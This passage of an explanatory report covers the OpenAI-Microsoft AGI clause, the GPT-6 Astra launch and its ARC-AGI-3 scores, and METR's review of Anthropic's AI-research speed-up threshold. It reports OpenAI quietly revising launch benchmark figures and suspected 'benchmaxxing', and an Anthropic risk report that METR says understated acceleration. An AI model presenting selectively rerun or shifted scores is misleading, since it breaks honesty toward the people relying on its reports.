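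Musk also claimed that GPT-4 was already AGI and therefore outside the licence. As evidence, he cited its 90th-percentile score on the bar exam and the fact that Microsoft's own researchers had called it an early, incomplete version of AGI. According to Axios' *Memos* (2024), OpenAI's strategy chief, Jason Kwon, disputed this in a memo to staff, writing that people still did overwhelmingly more of the economy's work than GPT-4 did, and that GPT-4 could not devise new solutions to old problems.

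Kwon was right about GPT-4, but the first of those arguments was about diffusion, while the contract's test was whether the system outperforms people. The exam scores Musk cited were no better as evidence of that. A trial could have settled the matter by comparing GPT-4's unaided work on a representative sample of jobs with the work of people who do those jobs for a living, and GPT-4 would have failed it badly.

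### A profit of $100 billion

In December 2024 the technology news site The Information reported on documents that OpenAI had given investors about a 2023 agreement with Microsoft. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) quotes the main passage. OpenAI would achieve AGI only when it had systems with "the ability to generate the maximum total profits" to which its earliest investors were entitled, about $100 billion. The Decoder describes this profit condition as an addition to the charter's wording, so a system would have had to meet both.

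OpenAI had capped its investors' profits, and the $100 billion figure was roughly what it would owe them at the cap, not an estimate of what an AGI would earn. California Insider reported from the Musk trial that Microsoft's share was $92 billion, about seven times the $13 billion it had invested. Microsoft's cap was due to rise by 20 percent a year from 2025, on top of inflation. Four of those 20 percent increases alone would have raised it to about $191 billion. If the definition of AGI followed the cap, the bar for AGI would have doubled in four years for reasons unrelated to intelligence.

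Profit is a bad measure of capability, even if the threshold never changes. Suppose a model saves its customers $50 billion a year and costs $5 billion a year to run. A company with no competitors could charge nearly the whole $50 billion, and its total profit would pass the $100 billion threshold in the third year. If several rivals sold equally good models, competition would push the price down towards $5 billion, and they might never reach the threshold. Under the clause, the first company would have AGI and the others would not, although their models were the same. A company could also reach the threshold in ten years by making a profit of $10 billion a year from a chatbot that never improved.

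The quoted passage refers to an ability to generate profits, not to profits already made. Thurrott's *Microsoft, OpenAI Tied AGI Metric to Profits, Not Intelligence* assumed that OpenAI had to earn $100 billion in a year, and heise online wrote that the model had to generate the profit. Under either reading, an accountant could have settled a dispute. But a claim that OpenAI is able to earn a total of $100 billion is a forecast, which OpenAI could have supported with one business plan and Microsoft could have challenged with another.

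The threshold mostly favoured Microsoft. OpenAI was heading for a loss of about $5 billion in 2024 and did not expect an annual profit until 2029, so Microsoft could deny for years that OpenAI had met the condition. OpenAI still stood to gain from an early declaration, but it had less chance of getting one accepted. The clause makes sense as a payment term, since it ensured that OpenAI could not shed its early investors before it was able to pay them, but AGI was an odd name for that condition.

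By mid-2025 the two companies openly disagreed. According to OODA Loop's summary of a Wall Street Journal report, OpenAI's executives thought they were close to being able to declare AGI, while Nadella doubted that anyone could reach such a benchmark and Microsoft wanted the clause removed. Each side's opinion of the technology matched its interest under the contract, so although both may have been sincere, an outsider could learn little about the technology from their opinions.

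### A panel without a published test

In 2025, OpenAI wanted to turn its profit-capped business into a more conventional company, but it needed Microsoft's approval. The two companies settled the restructuring and the AGI clause together. On 28 October, OpenAI (2025) announced that an independent expert panel would verify any AGI declaration the company made. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models and products now ran through 2032 and included models built after AGI, so a declaration could no longer end Microsoft's access.

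Verifying AGI could still cost Microsoft a lot of money. OpenAI was paying it about 20 percent of revenue, according to Reuters' *OpenAI’s AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract*, and the payments were to last until the panel verified AGI. OpenAI's revenue in 2025 was more than $20 billion, so verification would have saved it at least $4 billion a year, and more as its sales grew. Microsoft would also have lost its exclusive rights and its access to OpenAI's confidential research methods. OpenAI therefore had a financial interest in early verification, while Microsoft benefited from delay. Microsoft's stake of about 27 percent in OpenAI would have indirectly offset some of its loss.

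As TechRadar pointed out at the time, the companies had not explained who would sit on the panel, who would choose them or how they would decide. Without a published test, the verdict could depend on who was appointed. Suppose a system outperforms people in 60 of 100 equally common occupations, but those 60 are badly paid and account for only 40 percent of all wages. It would outperform people at "most economically valuable work" if the panel counted occupations, but not if it counted pay. AI experts have no special authority to choose between these measures, and at least $4 billion a year would have depended on the choice. The panel's verdict might have ended the legal dispute, but other qualified people could have reached the opposite verdict from the same evidence.

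The announced procedure also began only when OpenAI declared AGI. It protected Microsoft from a premature claim but didn't address Musk's complaint about OpenAI not declaring AGI, because the announcement gave nobody else a way to put a system before the panel.

### The terms since April 2026

On 27 February 2026, a joint statement published by OpenAI (2026) confirmed that the contract's definition of AGI and the process for determining whether it had been achieved were unchanged. Both were absent from the new terms, which Microsoft (2026) and OpenAI (2026) announced in identical words on 27 April. The table compares these terms with those announced in October.

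| | Announced October 2025 | Announced April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's licence to models and products | Through 2032, including models built after AGI; exclusive until AGI | Through 2032; not exclusive |
| OpenAI's revenue share payments to Microsoft | Until the panel verifies AGI, with payments spread over a longer period | Through 2030, at the same percentage, up to a total cap |
| Selling OpenAI's models to developers | Only through Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, until AGI | Through any cloud provider |
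| Microsoft's access to confidential research methods | Until the panel verifies AGI or through 2030, whichever is first | Not mentioned |
| Who determines that AGI exists | OpenAI declares it and the panel verifies it | Not mentioned |

The April announcement mentions neither AGI nor a panel. The companies wrote that payments would continue "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", which Willison took to mean that the clause was dead. Field, in *Microsoft and OpenAI’s famed AGI agreement is dead*, agreed and added that the independent panel was gone. Articles that describe the panel as current are repeating the October terms.

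Neither company disclosed the cap. The headline of AI Magazine's *OpenAI Caps Microsoft Revenue Share at US$38bn in New Deal* gives a figure, but a stronger source than a trade magazine needs to confirm it. Quartz (2026) reported, citing CNBC's source, that the revenue share rate stayed at 20 percent. If both numbers are right, OpenAI will reach the cap after $190 billion of revenue.

Under these terms, neither company gains anything from the other by declaring or denying AGI. A dispute over the payments would be about dates and revenue, which auditors can check.

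### Whether such clauses are worth having

The best reason for an AGI clause is that it makes two companies commit to a written definition of a term they could otherwise use however they liked, and agree on who will apply it. Unlike a mission statement, the clause also gave OpenAI's nonprofit an enforceable way to keep AGI from becoming one investor's property.

OpenAI and Microsoft got little of this benefit. They first used a definition from OpenAI's charter, which was not written as a legal test, and then added a profit target. OpenAI's own board was at first responsible for deciding whether the definition had been met, and later a panel was, but the companies never announced its members. A better clause might have worked, so their experience is stronger evidence against vague drafting than against the whole idea.

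Other industries have learned to avoid vague triggers. The Reuters column compares the clause with catastrophe bonds, whose buyers lose money if a disaster strikes. After a hurricane in 2008, a reinsurer and its bondholders fought for five years over what their bonds covered. Many later bonds depend instead on a measurement, such as wind speed at a particular place. Buyers of biotechnology companies similarly promise extra payments if the US Food and Drug Administration approves a drug by a given date.

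A precise trigger can fail to match the thing it is meant to track, a problem insurers call basis risk. A storm can flood a town while the wind stays just below the agreed speed, and then the bond pays nothing. The $100 billion threshold was especially prone to this problem, because profit is a much worse guide to capability than wind speed is to storm damage. FDA approval is a better trigger because the agency has its own standards of evidence and reviews drugs whether or not a merger depends on the result, but no comparable body exists for AGI.

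A workable clause would probably have to specify the work a system must do instead of referring to AGI. The parties could agree on a set of jobs and a limit on cost and human help, then have evaluators whom neither side can dismiss compare the system with experienced workers. This would not show whether the system was generally intelligent, but parties to a contract seldom need to know that.

### What OpenAI said in public

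Altman's public statements about AGI shifted repeatedly while the clause was in force. In January 2025, as rumours spread online, he wrote that OpenAI had not built AGI (Fortune, 2025). By August he was calling AGI "not a super useful term", according to The Decoder. Late that year he said "okay, fine, we built AGIs" in a podcast quoted by Windows Central. In February 2026 he told Forbes that "we basically have built AGI, or very close to it", then described this as a spiritual statement, not a literal one. Nadella replied, in Gizmodo's *Sam Altman Expects to Get What He Wants*, that AGI was nowhere near and that "it's not about Sam or me declaring it".

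When Altman made the last two of his statements, OpenAI could have formally declared AGI. If the panel had agreed, the company could have stopped sharing billions of dollars of revenue a year. OpenAI announced no declaration, perhaps because it expected the panel to refuse, or perhaps because it did not want a fight with a partner it still relied on. The claims were made in interviews, where being wrong carried no penalty, rather than to the panel, which would have checked them.

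A different contract could reverse the incentive. In February 2026 Amazon agreed to invest up to $50 billion in OpenAI. During the negotiations, Muppidi, Gardizy and Holmes had reported in *Amazon’s $50 Billion Investment in OpenAI Could Hinge on IPO, AGI* that the investment could depend on whether OpenAI went public or reached AGI. According to GeekWire, the final filings commit Amazon to $15 billion at first and $35 billion later. Amazon must pay the $35 billion if OpenAI goes public or if a milestone that the companies redacted is met, and it would have to pay within five business days of the milestone.

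Nobody outside the deal knows whether that milestone is AGI. Altman told CNBC that "we're not doing new deals that stop when AGI gets reached", which GeekWire took as a signal that it isn't. But his remark doesn't rule out a payment that falls due at AGI, because such a payment wouldn't end the deal. If the milestone is AGI, the $35 billion gives OpenAI an incentive to declare that it has been reached and Amazon an incentive to dispute it.

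A company can therefore want investors to believe that AGI has arrived while avoiding a formal finding that would antagonise its main supplier of computing power. It can also have a reason to deny that AGI has arrived, as OpenAI did when a court case concerned whether GPT-4 was AGI. To judge such statements, readers need to know which contracts were in force at the time and what a formal declaration would have triggered. When OpenAI spoke of an "AGI era" at the launch of GPT-6 Astra later in 2026, the phrase no longer affected what it owed Microsoft.

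## GPT-6 Astra and the "AGI era"

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, four months after AGI disappeared from its contract with Microsoft. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president and co-founder, ended a briefing for reporters by saying "Welcome to the AGI era", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). His claim was looser than some headlines, which treated this as an announcement that AGI had arrived. He thought people looking back in a few years might date the creation of AGI to about this time, and perhaps to this model. The Next Web's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026) reports that he left readers to decide whether Astra qualified, then added, "I think we're there." He also said that AGI had come in bits and pieces, not in the one big moment he once predicted, according to Forlini's *OpenAI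 launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet* (2026).

This claim would be hard to disprove because it is a personal opinion about an era and leaves the final decision to the listener. It was still stronger than what Brockman had said earlier in the year, when he told an interviewer he was "basically 70 to 80% there", according to R&D World.

OpenAI was more careful in writing. Its launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, calls the model the world's most intelligent and lists dozens of test results, but "AGI" appears only in the names of benchmarks. Five days later, in *The Work Now Within Reach*, OpenAI's finance chief, Friar (2026), called Astra "a major step forward in AI capability" and repeated that it was the world's most intelligent model. OpenAI is preparing to sell shares to the public, so it has good reason to be careful about what it publishes under its own name.

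In a podcast that Sources' *Trailer* dates to 1 September, two days before the launch, the chief executive, Sam Altman, called AGI "a very poorly defined" and "irrelevant marketing term". According to Information Age, he also said that AGI was "sort of" here, or at least close, and that a declaration of AGI would have no significance.

Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote on X on 6 September, without qualification, that "AGI has arrived". He was replying to the head of Crusoe, which built OpenAI's data centre in Abilene, Texas, and who had called the town "the birthplace of AGI". The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) points out that Huang also used the post to advertise the 100,000 or more Nvidia chips used to train Astra and the 400,000 coming next.

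TechSpot noted that this was Huang's second such declaration of the year. In the first, an interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, he used a very narrow definition, under which an AI agent would count as AGI if it created an app worth a billion dollars, even if the business soon failed. He put the odds of 100,000 such agents building a company like Nvidia at "0%". In September he gave no definition, so nobody could tell whether he thought those odds had improved.

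### What the speakers stood to gain

OpenAI was valued at more than $852 billion and was preparing to go public. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age that OpenAI needed to "achieve" AGI to keep raising money. The technology writer Siegler saw no downside for the company in using the term as marketing. The Microsoft contract no longer mentioned AGI, so OpenAI could also use the term without contractual consequences, which made its use weak evidence that AGI had arrived.

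Altman's dismissal also served OpenAI's interests. He preferred to speak of a "continuous ramp of superintelligence", which suits a company that sells a better model every few months and has no use for a fixed end point.

Nvidia had an even more direct interest. It sells chips to OpenAI and had invested $30 billion in it in February, so it gains from OpenAI's orders and from a rise in OpenAI's value. Huang may still be right, but his statement adds almost no evidence, because he would have had the same reasons to make it about a weaker model.

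On the day of Huang's post, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published an essay calling for extreme caution and predicting that voluntary slowdowns would become common. A slowdown would cost OpenAI sales, so the essay comes closer to a statement against interest than anything else said that week, although such warnings also advertise the product.

### How ARC-AGI-3 works

The main evidence for the claim came from a benchmark called ARC-AGI-3. The nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation, which created it, bases its tests on Chollet's idea that intelligence is efficiency at learning new skills. The benchmark consists of simple turn-based games without instructions. A player has to find out what the controls do, work out what counts as winning, and plan how to win. The games require only basic knowledge that everyone shares, and people can solve all of them.

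A top score also requires finishing the games in few actions. Before launching the benchmark, the foundation had about 500 members of the public play the games and calculated the median number of actions among those who completed each level. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra, at its highest reasoning setting, beat this median on 96 percent of levels and used 51.7 percent fewer actions on average. The foundation had expected people to remain more efficient than AI even after AI could solve the games, but Astra's results disproved that prediction within six months of the benchmark's release in March.

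Astra seems to have done this by turning each game into a small set of logical rules. It kept notes in its own shorthand, recording where objects were, which way the player was facing and the order in which things had to happen. In a separate setup that let it run code, Astra first wrote a program to find paths through a maze with guards, then added rules for combat, then a model of how the guards patrolled, and finally a script that compared its predictions with what happened on screen.

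Using fewer actions than people is a real achievement under Chollet's definition, but it doesn't mean that Astra learned more cheaply. The foundation paid its players $115 for a session of about nine games, plus $5 for each game they completed, or about $18 a game. Astra's best run cost $18,817, enough to pay people for more than a thousand completed games. The payments also gave players a reason to finish games but not to save moves. Some of Astra's advantage may come from thinking at length before each action, when a person could just press a few buttons to see what happens.

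### Two harnesses and two scores

ARC Prize ran Astra in two harnesses. Its standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface, and the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The second harness, the Provider Adapter, uses features that OpenAI built for its own models. It keeps Astra's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations so that they fit in the model's context window. Runs in the adapter cost roughly $17,000 to $23,000, compared with $26,000 to $50,000 in the standard harness.

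| Reasoning effort | Score in standard harness | Score in Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

With reasoning effort set to none, Astra scored 96.7 percent in the adapter, 34 points more than with maximum effort in the standard harness. If that setting turns hidden reasoning off, the adapter had little of it to preserve, and most of the gain must have come from keeping the conversation. The headline figure of 99.9 percent is the best of six runs, the lowest of which scored 96.7, so the differences among them may be mostly luck.

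OpenAI's launch page compared Astra's 99.9 percent with 7.8 percent for its previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* explains that Sol got its score in the standard harness, and acknowledges that the outlet's own launch coverage had repeated the comparison. Astra's score used the adapter, so the comparison changes both the model and the harness. Of the 92-point gap, about 55 points remain when both models use the standard harness, and the other 37 come from moving Astra to the adapter. These figures don't show how much the adapter would have helped Sol.

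The fair comparison is between 62.7 and 7.8 percent, which is still an eightfold increase from one OpenAI model to the next. The 62.7 percent score is also more than double the 30.2 percent scored by Claude Opus 5, from OpenAI's rival Anthropic. Willison (2026) notes in *GPT-6 Astra* that the comparison lacks Anthropic's stronger Claude Fable 5, which had no published score.

There is a decent case for each harness. ARC Prize thinks the standard one gives a model everything it needs to solve the games, and that a future AGI should be able to manage with it. Because the interface is the same for everyone, differences in scores reflect the models rather than the engineering around them. The opposing argument is that the standard harness makes a model lose its train of thought after every move, a handicap that neither customers using the model nor human players face. OpenAI's page says that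 the adapter's settings better match real-world performance and do not specifically target ARC-AGI-3.

Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* objects that rival developers cannot use the adapter. The Next Web reports that the adapter relies on documented features that any developer can call. Both can be true, since anyone can run Astra this way but Anthropic cannot run Claude on OpenAI's system. Rivals can build their own harnesses, and The Next Web reports that Nvidia built one that took Claude Opus 5 from 30.2 percent to clearing every level.

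That result makes the standard score better for comparing Astra with other models. If an older rival can also clear the games with enough help, a score near 100 percent is weak evidence of which model is ahead. The adapter score is more relevant to someone deciding whether to use Astra, since the adapter is closer to what they would be using. ARC Prize now publishes both scores.

### The figures OpenAI revised

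OpenAI published its launch page shortly after 2 p.m., withdrew it for reasons it said it could not disclose, and put it back with different numbers. *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026) compares archived copies of the page. Astra's listed hallucination rate (how often it makes things up) fell from 4.2 to 2 percent, then returned to 4.2. The listed score for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 on FrontierMath Tier 4, a test of very hard mathematics, fell from 87.8 to 78 percent, then rose to 83. A later version of the page gives 87.8 again.

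Not every change helped Astra. OpenAI raised two Anthropic scores on a health benchmark and temporarily raised Sol's score on a test of recent software vulnerabilities from 5.5 to 11.5 percent. The page now shows 5.5 again, with a footnote explaining that a limit on the number of turns lowered Sol's score. Before the launch, a draft for journalists listed Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score as 98.6 percent. This matches ARC Prize's result at maximum effort, so OpenAI had probably just replaced one genuine run with a better one.

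OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points depending on the exact version of the model, the harness and the run, and that it had made the changes to give its best estimates. Such variation could explain the 2.2-point change in the hallucination figure, but not a drop of nearly ten points for a competitor. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, researchers at Stanford University, suspected "benchmaxxing", the practice of rerunning tests under different conditions to get the highest score. They also complained that OpenAI's technical documentation omitted the number of questions in its hallucination test. Vincent Sunn Chen of Snorkel AI, a company that works on evaluation, was not surprised by last-minute changes because the model and its settings are often still changing in the days before a launch. He wanted companies to state what they changed whenever they revise a score.

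Because the largest changes were later reversed, the episode looks more like haste than a plan to deceive. It casts more doubt on the precision of launch tables than on the size of Astra's lead, since a difference of two or three points between rival models may disappear when someone reruns the test.

### Mixed results from outside OpenAI

Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models, found much less progress overall. On its Intelligence Index, an average of several tests, Astra scored 61.2 and Sol 60.9. Claude Fable 5.1 scored more than four points higher than Astra. OpenAI included these figures in its launch table. Developers pay per token, a fragment of text, and Astra's price per token was two and a half times Sol's. Astra cost about 75 percent more than Sol per task on the index.

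Some of the individual results were much better. On a knowledge test, Astra's hallucination rate was 51 percent, down from Sol's 92 percent. That is still far above the 4.2 percent on OpenAI's internal test, which shows that a hallucination rate depends heavily on the questions asked. Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked Astra joint first in coding by 9 September, after rebuilding its tests to make them harder.

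Epoch AI, a research group, combines many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. MindStudio's *GPT-6 Astra Benchmarks*, a blog post from a company that sells AI software, reports that Astra set a record on the index and made a small gain on a set of unsolved mathematical problems. Epoch AI estimates that the best score on the index has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so a leading model can set a record just by keeping up with the trend.

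These results differ from the ARC-AGI-3 result, but both can be true, because an average can stay flat while a model improves greatly at one thing and slips at others. That appears to have happened here. But someone claiming that the model has crossed a threshold in *general* intelligence would have hoped to see the average rise. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra* now lists the model as deprecated and recommends its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

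### Most economically valuable work

Brockman defined AGI as "generally smarter than humans". OpenAI's charter is more demanding and requires highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. Most of the relevant benchmarks showed progress.

| Test | What it covers | Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutomationBench, run by OpenAI | Business workflows with several steps | 41.4% | 18.1% |
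| AutomationBench-AA, run by Artificial Analysis | Its own version of the same benchmark | 69% | 60% |
| Agents' Last Exam | Professional tasks for AI agents | 59.3% | 53.6% |
| OSWorld 2.0 | Using ordinary computer programs, with partial credit | 72.6% | 65.7% |
| OpenAI's internal data science tasks | Data analysis | 40.9% | 30.5% |
| GDP.pdf | Professional documents; attempts that met every criterion | 31% | 27% |
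| GDPval-AA v2 | Tasks from 44 occupations | About 45 Elo points below Sol | |

The broadest of these tests is GDPval-AA, which Artificial Analysis adapted from a dataset OpenAI created to measure economically valuable tasks. It is also the one on which Astra did worse than its predecessor, Sol, trailing by 45 Elo points. Under the usual formula for Elo, a rating system from chess, Astra's work would be preferred to Sol's in about 44 percent of direct comparisons. OpenAI reported no GDPval result on its launch page.

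Astra may have done worse because it stopped sooner. It took 24 turns per task, against 45 for Sol and 60 for Claude Fable 5.1. If so, it could probably have done better by working longer, and a different harness or instruction might get it to do that, but an employer would still have received the weaker work.

The bigger difficulty is that the charter's definition requires a comparison with people on work, and OpenAI's page gives no human score for any of the work tests it lists. Astra's 41.4 percent on AutomationBench doesn't prove that office workers would do better, since they might fail some of the workflows too. GDPval-AA only ranks models against one another. ARC-AGI-3 does compare Astra with people, but on games rather than paid work.

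The autonomy requirement is a further obstacle. If an agent fails more than half of a set of business workflows, someone has to check all of them to find the failures, even if a person would have failed as often. An agent that can operate any program can attempt most office jobs, which lends some support to Brockman's argument that computer use could mark the start of the AGI era. But attempting a job is much easier than doing it better than the person who holds it. When Epoch AI later tried leading models on its own staff's work, none met the standard it expects of employees.

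### Judging the claim by its definition

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, the 2026 paper that tested an earlier arrival claim against several families of definition, also provides criteria for judging definitions. Aguilera Briones rates a definition high, partial or low on five points to assess whether it could settle a public dispute. The table gives the paper's ratings for the OpenAI charter's definition and Chollet's. The last column applies the same criteria to the definition Brockman used, which the paper did not rate.

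| Criterion | OpenAI's charter | Chollet's definition | "Generally smarter than humans" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competent people could agree on the result of a test | Partial | High | Low |
| Breadth is required, and fixed before results are known | Partial | High | Partial |
| The role of autonomy is explicit | Partial | Partial | Low |
| The standard of comparison is precise | Partial | High | Low |
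| The rule keeps the same meaning over time | Partial | Partial | Low |

Rebecca Johnson, an AI evaluation expert at the University of Sydney, made the same objection to Brockman's definition in Information Age. She asked which humans Astra was supposed to be smarter than, at what, and with which tools. The definition gets one partial rating because the word "generally" requires some breadth, but it otherwise lets a speaker choose the people and the tasks after seeing the results. Other raters might score some of these cells differently, and Aguilera Briones acknowledges that no independent test has shown whether raters would agree.

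The high rating for the testability of Chollet's definition now looks generous, because even a perfect score on ARC Prize's test, ARC-AGI-3, cannot confirm a claim of AGI, although a low score can count against one. ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Astra nearly completed the test, but the foundation said it was "not claiming that it is AGI". It pointed out that the test's games are closed and predictable, unlike the real world.

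This invites the complaint that sceptics raise the standard for AGI whenever a model meets it. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* makes this complaint about the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who helped develop one definition of AGI and then relied on a more demanding list of requirements from a bet. The complaint is fair when someone changes the standard after seeing the result, but it doesn't apply to ARC Prize, which said when it launched the benchmark that a perfect score would not prove AGI. Marcus could answer the complaint by having Astra scored on the definition he helped write.

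The paper's sixth criterion is an unrated audit of who controls the definition: who wrote it, who benefits from the verdict, who certifies the result, whether anyone outside can check or appeal, and who may change the rule. For Brockman's claim, OpenAI wrote the definition, benefits from a positive verdict and can change the wording at any time. Nobody certifies the result, since Brockman left that to the reader. The only outside body to examine the main evidence declined to draw his conclusion.

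Huang's September statement can't be assessed on the first five criteria because it contains no definition. His earlier definition, about an app worth a billion dollars, could be tested, but it had little to do with general intelligence, since an agent could meet it with one lucky product.

The launch showed that an AI system can work out unfamiliar games without instructions and, with its memory intact, solve them in fewer moves than most people who finish them. Earlier models' inability to do this had been a serious objection to calling them AGI, and Astra weakened that objection considerably. To support the claim that Astra was AGI under its own charter, OpenAI would have had to give Astra and experienced workers the same jobs from a broad sample of occupations, with graders who did not know whose work they were reading. No experiment could have settled the question under the definition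 Brockman chose, because OpenAI had not said what result would count as failure.

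## Anthropic's threshold for AI that speeds up AI research

Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival, has committed itself to a more measurable standard than talk of an "AGI era". Its safety policy sets capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which the company promises extra safeguards. One of them concerns how much AI speeds up the company's own research. On 10 November 2026, Anthropic told prospective shareholders that it had met this threshold.

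### Why research speed matters and how to measure it

People who expect a break with the past care more about this threshold than about any exam or game, because faster research can produce AI that speeds up research further, as it does in *AI 2027*. If AI doubles a laboratory's pace once and the pace then holds, the laboratory makes progress in three years that would have taken six at the old pace. If the pace doubles every year, it makes progress that would have taken 2 + 4 + 8, or 14, years. Ho and Whitfill, in an essay for Epoch AI, write that the size of this acceleration may be the most consequential question about the future of AI, and that the data behind the debate are shakier than most people realise.

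The most direct measure is how fast a company's models improve. But a burst of hiring, extra chips or a lucky idea can also speed up improvement, so this measure can't isolate AI's contribution.

Staff output is easier to count but harder to interpret. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, considered what an eightfold rise in code output at Anthropic implies about research. AI may have made coding only moderately faster, but extra code is so useful that researchers produce far more of it. Or coding may have become at least 23 times as fast, but extra code is worth little on its own, so researchers have moved their time to other work. In the second case, if they used to spend half their time coding, writing eight times the code at 23 times the speed would take about 17 percent of their time, leaving 83 percent for everything else, up from 50. The rest of the job would then get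 about 1.7 times as much time as before, a much smaller change than the eightfold rise in code suggests.

Limited computing power complicates both measures. If AI lets researchers set up ten times as many experiments but the laboratory has no more chips, most of them will wait in a queue. The laboratory can still make faster progress if it learns more from each hour of computing, by choosing better experiments or training an equally good model with fewer calculations. A company could also track which parts of the work AI has taken over. Epoch AI has divided AI research into more than sixty tasks and rated how far it thinks current AI automates each one, on a scale from 0 to 5.

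### The threshold and the August risk report

Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (RSI is recursive self-improvement) that Anthropic set its threshold at the point where AI speeds up its research enough to make two years of progress in one. The threshold applies whether the company has observed this speed-up or only expects it. By then, Anthropic plans to have made its AI harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens in its AI development.

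Anthropic's reports on where it stood relative to the threshold had already drawn criticism. In May, METR (2026) reviewed a February risk report and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. The report relied partly on a staff survey that METR considered too small and poorly framed to show much. METR also thought the argument left out the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before fully automating it. That same month, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2026) wrote in *Automating AI Research* that AI was already "good enough to automate a major component of AI R&D".

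In its public risk report in August, Anthropic acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR also read a private version, which was less definite. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version's central estimate was just below two, and that Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two".

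The public wording was accurate about the central estimate, but it implied that the result was safely on one side of the threshold when Anthropic could not tell which side it was on. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR as saying that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration.

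### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR published that review on 5 November together with a larger study. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the team, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, held about fifteen interviews and examined data on benchmarks, computing, headcount and AI use. They did not try out Anthropic's unreleased models themselves.

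Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. Well-specified tasks have a clear goal and a result that someone can grade. The table lists this judgement alongside other figures from 2026.

| Estimate | Speed-up | What it describes |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's public August report | Less than 2 | Effect of AI on research speed |
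| Anthropic's document on Claude Haiku 5.5 | 1.7 | Benchmark progress, without the newest unreleased models |
| METR's main benchmark estimate | 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) | Benchmark progress since October 2025, including those models |
| METR's estimate under other assumptions | 1.1 to 2.9 | The same scores, analysed differently |
| METR's estimate using all developers' models | 1.4 | Benchmark progress |
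| METR's overall judgement | About 2; 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it | Progress on well-specified tasks, from all the evidence |
| Anthropic staff in informal polls | About 12 | Their own productivity with the best internal model |

The benchmark estimates use Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. METR compared how steeply the scores rose before and after October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure is higher than the earlier 1.7 because it includes unreleased models. Anthropic had finished training three such models since July, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* An outsider who looked only at product launches would have missed part of the rise.

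The confidence interval covers only uncertainty in each model's score, so it makes the estimate look more certain than it is. An index of this kind has no natural unit. If a company's models gain 10 points in one year and 19 in the next, progress was 1.9 times as fast only if a point near the top of the scale represents as much progress as a point lower down. That depends on an assumption about how the difficulty of tasks is distributed. Changing that assumption produced the range from 1.1 to 2.9, and Brinsa reports that most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

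The lower figure of 1.4 has two possible explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or it may tune its models to benchmarks less than rivals do. METR also warns that Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, and that the index favours tasks that are easy to check. But some growth rates had recently increased again, and the index has sometimes risen more slowly than the models' real-world effects.

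Working out how much of the acceleration came from AI was harder. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain it. It thought other factors probably played a large part in late 2025, but guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the acceleration by October 2026. One researcher said that people used to skip experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they tried far more. Another said hiring was probably the biggest factor. METR gave little weight to the staff polls, which were emoji votes. Research may also speed up less than individual work does, because a person who works 12 times as fast may still have to wait for a training run.

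The 80 percent matters because the threshold, as Rodriguez describes it, concerns the speed-up that AI causes. If progress is 1.9 times as fast and AI accounts for 80 percent of the extra 0.9, AI alone raises the pace to about 1.7 times. The same calculation gives 1.8 for METR's figure of 2, and 2.6 for its upper figure of 3. Only the last exceeds the threshold of 2. thezvi reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher who read the assessment and the policy, thought Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. The estimates are too uncertain for anyone to say whether the true figure is above or below 2.

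### The evidence Anthropic removed

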